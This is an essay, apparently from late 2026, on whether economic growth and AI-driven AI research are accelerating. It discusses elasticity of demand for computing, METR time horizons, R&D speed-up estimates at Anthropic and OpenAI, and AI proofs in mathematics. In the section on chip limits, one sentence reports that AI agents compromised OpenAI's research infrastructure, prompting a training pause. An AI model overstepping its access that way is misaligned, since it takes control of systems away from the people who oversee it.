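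Roodman replied in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether growth rises in full proportion to the size of the economy. He added that any positive exponent, including Roodman's own 0.55, still leads to infinity eventually. The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't make the early data any better. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems about right.

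On Roodman's curve, the decades since 1950 are an anomaly that might end. But in Hanson's account, long stretches of steady growth are normal, and the two earlier jumps provide very little evidence about when the next will come.

### Rich countries since 1970

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that growth in the richest countries has slowed. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calculated that US output per hour of work rose by 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 but only 1.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. Output per person slowed less, partly because many more women took paid jobs.

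His explanation is that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine changed almost every part of daily life, and could do so only once. Computers changed a narrower range of activities, mainly communication, entertainment and information processing. They brought one decade of faster productivity growth, from the mid-1990s to about 2004. If he is right, chips improved very rapidly while growth slowed in the economy that used them.

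Gordon's account of past growth is stronger than his forecast. He expected US output per person to grow by 0.8% a year between 2015 and 2040, but so far it has grown roughly twice as fast. Modis also predicted a slowdown. In 2012 he fitted an S-curve to US output and forecast that growth would progressively slow from 2013, but the economy has since grown faster than it did in the dozen years before that.

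Kurzweil's economic forecasts were far more optimistic. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes his 2005 prediction that the debt then accumulating "will seem like a molehill by 2040". US federal debt has since roughly doubled relative to output.

In the latest US figures, output growth looks strong and productivity growth looks ordinary. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised official estimate reported by Axios in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, found that output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is between Gordon's average for the years after 1970 and his higher average for the 50 years before. It is at the low end of the range for the past two years, so productivity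 growth isn't currently speeding up.

One reason for the difference is that building a data centre adds to output immediately, even if no one ever does useful work with it. The upward revision to output came from consumer spending and AI-driven business investment. Kotlikoff (2026), in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, reports that AI is on track to account for more than half of US net domestic investment by 2028. The output figure is therefore good evidence of a building boom but weak evidence that AI has made workers more productive. It also covers only one quarter, and the gains from new technology can take years to appear.

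### Cheap computing and the demand for it

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin considered two possible results of a thousandfold improvement in computing over 20 years. Computers might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, which would not transform the economy. Or they might take over one activity after another, as they had with photography and music, until much of the economy improved as fast as computer chips.

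The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls to a fraction f of its old level and the elasticity is e, the quantity bought is multiplied by (1/f)^e. Spending is the price times the quantity:

| Elasticity | Spending at $1 a unit | At 10 cents | At 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 | $32 | $10 |
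| 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1.5 | $100 | $316 | $1,000 |

If the price of computing falls a hundredfold and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, people buy ten times as much computing, but it shrinks as a share of the economy. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy a thousand times as much and the share grows.

That share determines how much computing adds to overall growth. Suppose productivity rises by 40% a year in computing and 1% in everything else. If computing makes up 5% of the economy, the weighted average is about 3%. The average drops to 1.4% if computing's share falls to 1%, and rises to 20.5% if the share reaches 50%. Growth stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which is why Quiggin called the situation a knife-edge.

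In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above 1. He suggested it might stay near 1 because many problems resemble weather forecasting, where each further improvement takes far more computing than the last. He admitted he hadn't worked this through.

A reader replied to his post that elasticity is a symptom, not a cause. If computers become able to do almost anything, people will find uses for more computing and the elasticity will turn out to be high. This seems right, and it makes the argument less useful for forecasting, because past elasticities reflect what earlier computers could do.

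Quiggin (2026) reposted the argument in November with a new introduction on AI. He wrote that for decades the elasticity had been close enough to 1 to keep information technology's share of the economy broadly constant. He now thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. Society would still benefit a lot, but investors would lose most of the money they put into data centres.

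Epoch AI recorded a 16-fold rise in spending on AI chips between early 2023 and late 2025, while the price of computing power fell only about threefold. The much higher elasticity these figures might suggest doesn't measure customers' response to price alone, because AI systems also became more capable over those years and technology companies were building in advance of the revenue they hoped for.

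Diane Coyle writes in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that almost all economic studies of AI estimate how far it could raise productivity, and few examine what people will want the extra output for.

### If AI can do most jobs

Quiggin's knife-edge matters much less if AI can replace most workers. Demand for computing would then include demand for nearly everything people now pay one another to do, from accounting to driving, which is a large part of the economy.

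Replacing labour with machines would also remove a limit on growth. If labour earns 60% of income, a standard textbook formula implies that doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 32%, because each worker has more equipment but no more time. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output. Their owners could then reinvest the proceeds in more machines without waiting for more workers to be born and trained.

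Automation alone has not had this effect so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage in a process of automation that has run for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to computer chips. Growth rates were fairly constant through most of the twentieth century, even though machines kept taking over tasks. The counter-argument is that AI, unlike earlier machines, might not leave many tasks that only people can do.

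Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that standard theory allows an explosion. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing very quickly, but they think double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely, because it requires all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
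- Someone can afford to buy the output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI speeds up research enough for technology itself to grow explosively.

The condition about spending is close to Quiggin's argument. As automated goods get cheaper, people may spend more of their money on land, care from another person, or anything else that AI can't supply. The small share of spending that goes to automated goods would then limit growth, however productive the machines are.

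Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4% to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, which they note is already a large change. Over 15 years, an economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles, while one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large. Moll and Imas have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes what faster growth might involve. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Coyle compares the extreme rate with China's rise, but China averaged only about 10%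 a year in its fastest decades.

Published estimates vary just as widely. Wachter and Wachter contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate, that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over a whole decade, with Amodei's vision of multi-trillion-dollar spending on infrastructure. Their own model gives expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. Productivity growth of 2.1% in 2026 is compatible with the low estimates and doesn't yet rule out the high ones, but in the extreme scenario growth would have to reach 15% within only about four years.

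## AI systems that speed up AI research

World economic growth hasn't accelerated for decades, but a feedback loop could start in one industry long before it affected national accounts. AI research is the obvious place to look for one, because AI systems can help build their successors, as in Good's intelligence explosion. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was improving faster than before and that AI systems were part of the reason. It is much less clear whether the pace will keep rising.

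### The length of task a model can complete

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

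chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. People often take the horizon for the time a model can keep working, but a model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person all day.

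| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | Near the limit of the test |

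The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and the one for Mythos Preview is a METR result quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought this much too conservative.

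### Has the doubling time shortened?

METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and recalculated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time has therefore shortened since the early years. On the revised tasks, the 95% range for models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the 162 to 223 days that METR first gave for the whole period. But there is no sign of further shortening during 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's estimate for the period since 2023 at 129 days as of October, almost the same as in January. This isn't conclusive, because the strongest new models had become too capable for the test to measure well.

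Some of the earlier speed-up may also come from measuring progress by task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In the table, the horizon doubled about every 75 days from GPT-4o to o3, with more than half of those doublings below 30 minutes, and about every 115 days from o3 to Opus 4.6. This fits Fithian's finding, but the ranges are so wide that the comparison is only suggestive.

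The long tasks are the weakest part of the data. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the human times for the rest. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single value, unless METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which no one can check from the public data.

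In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress on some capabilities remained exponential, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

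### A single score from many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more ground than METR's tasks because it combines results from dozens of tests. It assumes that a model's score on a test is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is a constant for each test. Epoch AI estimates all of these together, so it can compare an old model with a new one that never took the same tests, as long as other models link them.

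The index resembles the Elo rating in chess. Each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor, so gaining the same number of points every year is comparable to steady exponential growth, and gaining more points each year than the last is acceleration in the strict sense. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until spring 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that.

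Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

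dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that it also fit a less dramatic pattern quite well, with a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived and then growth at 1.63 times the old rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. This matters for forecasting because a jump from moving to a new family of models doesn't repeat every year.

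Any index of this kind also depends on the curve it assumes. Test results show which of two models is better, and the formula converts that ranking into distances between models. The same results would show more acceleration if the upper part of the scale were stretched, and less if it were compressed.

### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence removed

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

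Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment, and METR could state its overall conclusions freely, so its judgement deserves some weight. It is still a judgement, though, and the public index data would fit a speed-up from more chips and larger models almost as well as one from AI doing research.

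In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97, practically a factor of two, from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that statement. The public wording attracted attention because twice the old pace is the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in Anthropic's safety policy.

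### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. People supervised the work that Claude led.

If AI took over 26% of a fixed list of work without using any of the researchers' time, they would finish the remaining 74% in 74% of the time, a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. The real effect could be smaller if Claude led projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, or if supervision took up much of the time saved. It could also be larger, because AI helps with work that people lead. The rise from 1% to 26% shows that the company's way of working changed quickly, but it can't be converted into a rate of progress.

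Code output has the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed about eight times as much code as before. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's time-horizon paper, argued that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it for smaller benefits, such as testing ideas they would previously have dismissed. If half of a researcher's work is not coding and AI doesn't speed it up, useful output can at most double, even if coding takes no time.

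OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, counting eight hours of an AI agent's running time as one agent-workday. This ratio measures an input, since an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures.

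OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) asks instead how often agents finish the job. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates for tasks completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcomes and dropped the uncertain cases. The times are estimates too. Because researchers choose what to delegate, the table understates the improvement if they hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn which jobs agents do well and delegate those.

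These OpenAI figures allow a rough check on METR's. Fitting METR's curve to them gives a time horizon of a little over two hours in October, far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for the best models. The growth rates are closer. OpenAI's horizon doubles every three and a half to five months, and METR's doubles about every four. Real work appears to be harder for AI than test tasks of the same length, but AI doesn't appear to be improving much more slowly at it.

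Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the same data more pessimistically. He compares horizons, the lengths of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and finds that those extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. His criticism applies mainly to forecasts that treat a test horizon as the length of job an AI system can take over in an office, and it seems right about those forecasts.

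### How much must AI help to double the pace?

If AI has doubled the overall pace at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning:

1. AI capabilities depend on software improvements and on the computing power used for training. If each normally contributes half of the growth and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. If software contributes two-thirds, the factor is 2.5.
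2. Software improvements come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need chips. If the two matter equally and the chips stay the same, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for software, which requires 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the requirement is higher, perhaps 10 times.

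Anthropic's staff informally put the benefit at about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weaker support than it looks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found it poor evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are much better now, but people may be no better at judging how much they help.

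### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The loop sustains itself only if each gain in research ability produces another at least as large. The table shows the gains through four rounds, starting with one doubling of research ability.

| Next gain from each doubling | Size of the gains, in doublings | Total improvement after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half a doubling | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 3.7-fold, never exceeding 4-fold |
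| One doubling | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16-fold |
| 1.2 doublings | 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 | 41-fold |

If each round of AI-assisted research brings a smaller percentage gain than the last, the feedback loop fades out, though it still produces a useful improvement. If the percentage gain stays the same and every round takes the same time, the result is steady exponential growth. The growth rate rises only if the percentage gains increase or the rounds get shorter.

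In the equation that Bloom and colleagues used for chips, a technology's growth rate is proportional to research effort times A^(−β), where A is the level of the technology and a higher β means that improvement gets harder faster. If AI does the research and its effort grows in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(1 − β), so growth accelerates if β is below 1 and slows if β is above 1. If experiments on a fixed supply of chips matter as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, the threshold falls to 0.5.

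AI software would pass both tests if its β were close to that of chips (0.2), but would fail both if its β were close to that of the US economy (above 3). Its actual β is too uncertain to tell whether it passes, because researchers, chips and spending have all grown together.

A doubling of the pace doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. If a lab doubled its rate of progress once and stayed at the new rate, it would get a large one-off benefit, and its curve would be a steeper but steady exponential. Cotra thinks the speed-up could compound, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one year of faster progress is too little data to tell a single step from the start of a rising curve. The same problem arose in information technology, where two steady exponentials with one break between them fitted the records about as well as a curve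 that kept bending upwards.

### Chips, experiments and diminishing returns

The most concrete limit is the supply of chips. AI researchers have to test their ideas on expensive hardware that takes years to design and manufacture. OpenAI's records show how scarce it is. When new security rules in August restricted work on one class of models, that class's share of computing fell by 59%. Within a week, other work was using about 85% of the freed capacity, which wouldn't have happened if the company had idle chips.

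One reply is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. An improvement that halves the computing needed to train a model lets a lab run twice as many experiments of the same size. This helps only if small experiments are informative, and some methods that work in small models fail in large ones. Researchers then have to test at full scale, where a single run can take months.

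Another argument against continued acceleration is that research yields diminishing returns, which has strong support from other technologies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors), Mowshowitz (2026) answers that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. METR's finding is relevant because it saw inside Anthropic, but the company removed much of the supporting evidence. A year is also a short time in which to notice ideas running out, since the rising cost of progress in chips was visible only over decades.

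Judgement may be harder to automate than code. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. In METR's November tests, staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, so the remaining human work would increasingly determine how fast research moves. People who expect an explosion can point out that agents' success on longer research tasks more than doubled in seven months, and that weak judgement in 2026 may be as temporary as weak coding was in 2023. So far, the evidence for rapid improvement is much stronger for tasks with clear answers than for tasks that require judgement.

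Companies can also slow the loop deliberately. In the summer of 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks. Other experiments continued under tighter controls.

### Mathematics in 2026

AI has clearly changed the pace of research in at least one field besides its own, mathematics. In 2025 a team tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the system slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8. One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have obtained any single result in a few months.

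Progress on the Riemann hypothesis shows how much changed in the next year. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that encodes how the primes are distributed. It states that the function's infinitely many zeros, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. Mathematicians couldn't prove this for all of those zeros, but they proved it for more than one-third of them in 1974 and more than 40% in 1989. The proven share then rose slowly to 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced on 10 August that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share to 67.2%, though it had failed to prove the hypothesis itself.

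By October, AI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This version says that all the zeros lie within a fixed distance of the line, and that this distance is less than the furthest they could otherwise reach. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several checking programs.

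This change was sudden, and nobody has enough data to say whether it was exponential. Picking famous problems after AI had solved them doesn't explain it, because the Clay Mathematics Institute published its list of seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. People solved one of them in the next 26 years. AI systems then helped to solve two in three months, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluids in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November, although mathematicians dispute how much the Navier–Stokes solution owed to human work. In October, OpenAI also released 722 papers on more than 370 open problems.

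Whether mathematics itself is progressing that much faster depends on what counts as progress. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, and that these proofs don't. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Requiring insight seems too strict, because other mathematicians can now rely on the theorem whether or not they understand the proof. But human understanding is the next bottleneck, since working through OpenAI's papers alone may take people months or years.

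### What other fields lack

Mathematics suits AI for two reasons. A computer can check a formal proof reliably and with little computation, so developers can train models by trial and error on huge numbers of problems, and a model can discard its own failed attempts. The work also requires no laboratory or patients, and no waiting for experimental results.

| Field | How people check a result | Time spent waiting on the physical world |
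|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program checks every step of a formal proof | None |
| Software | Automated tests catch many errors but not poor design | Very little |
| AI research | Tests score a model quickly, but the value of a research direction takes much longer to judge | Weeks or months for large training runs |
| Crop breeding | Field trials | At least a growing season for each trial |
| Drug development | Trials in patients | Years |

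AI research falls between mathematics and the experimental sciences, which is one reason to expect it to speed up sooner than medicine but less cleanly than mathematics. Some fields could move up the table if researchers found faster ways to test results. AlphaFold's developers, for example, could compare predictions with known protein structures. Other fields have delays that intelligence can't remove. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* quotes examples from Anthropic, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use.

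### Has the singularity begun?

Several technology executives said in 2026 that the singularity had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements, which use the word "singularity" in different ways.

Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, wrote to investors in August that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st". Their evidence was that incorporations through Stripe had more than doubled, sign-ups had risen by 50%, and the typical new customer had earned 50% more than one from 2025 had at the same stage. These changes are large, but they concern the founding of businesses, which isn't a singularity in Vinge's, Good's or Kurzweil's sense. Stripe's customers also aren't a representative sample of the economy. An analysis of US census data found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 and little change in the number of larger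 ones.

The combined revenue of leading AI companies has grown faster largely because Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI, became a bigger part of the total. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that this revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold.

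Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in July. Neither quotation includes a testable definition. Both men have talked about people eventually merging with computers, which is what Kurzweil means by the singularity, but that hasn't happened. If they meant that AI had begun to improve itself, the claim had some support, though OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity "in the foothills".

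Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most testable claim. He told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year, defining it as the point when AI accelerates science to a pace that people struggle to keep up with. This is a weaker definition than the one in Vinge's essay, in which superhuman minds make the future unpredictable. Mathematics meets Clark's definition, since AI is producing proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. AI research may be starting to meet it, but drug development doesn't, because human trials still limit its pace.
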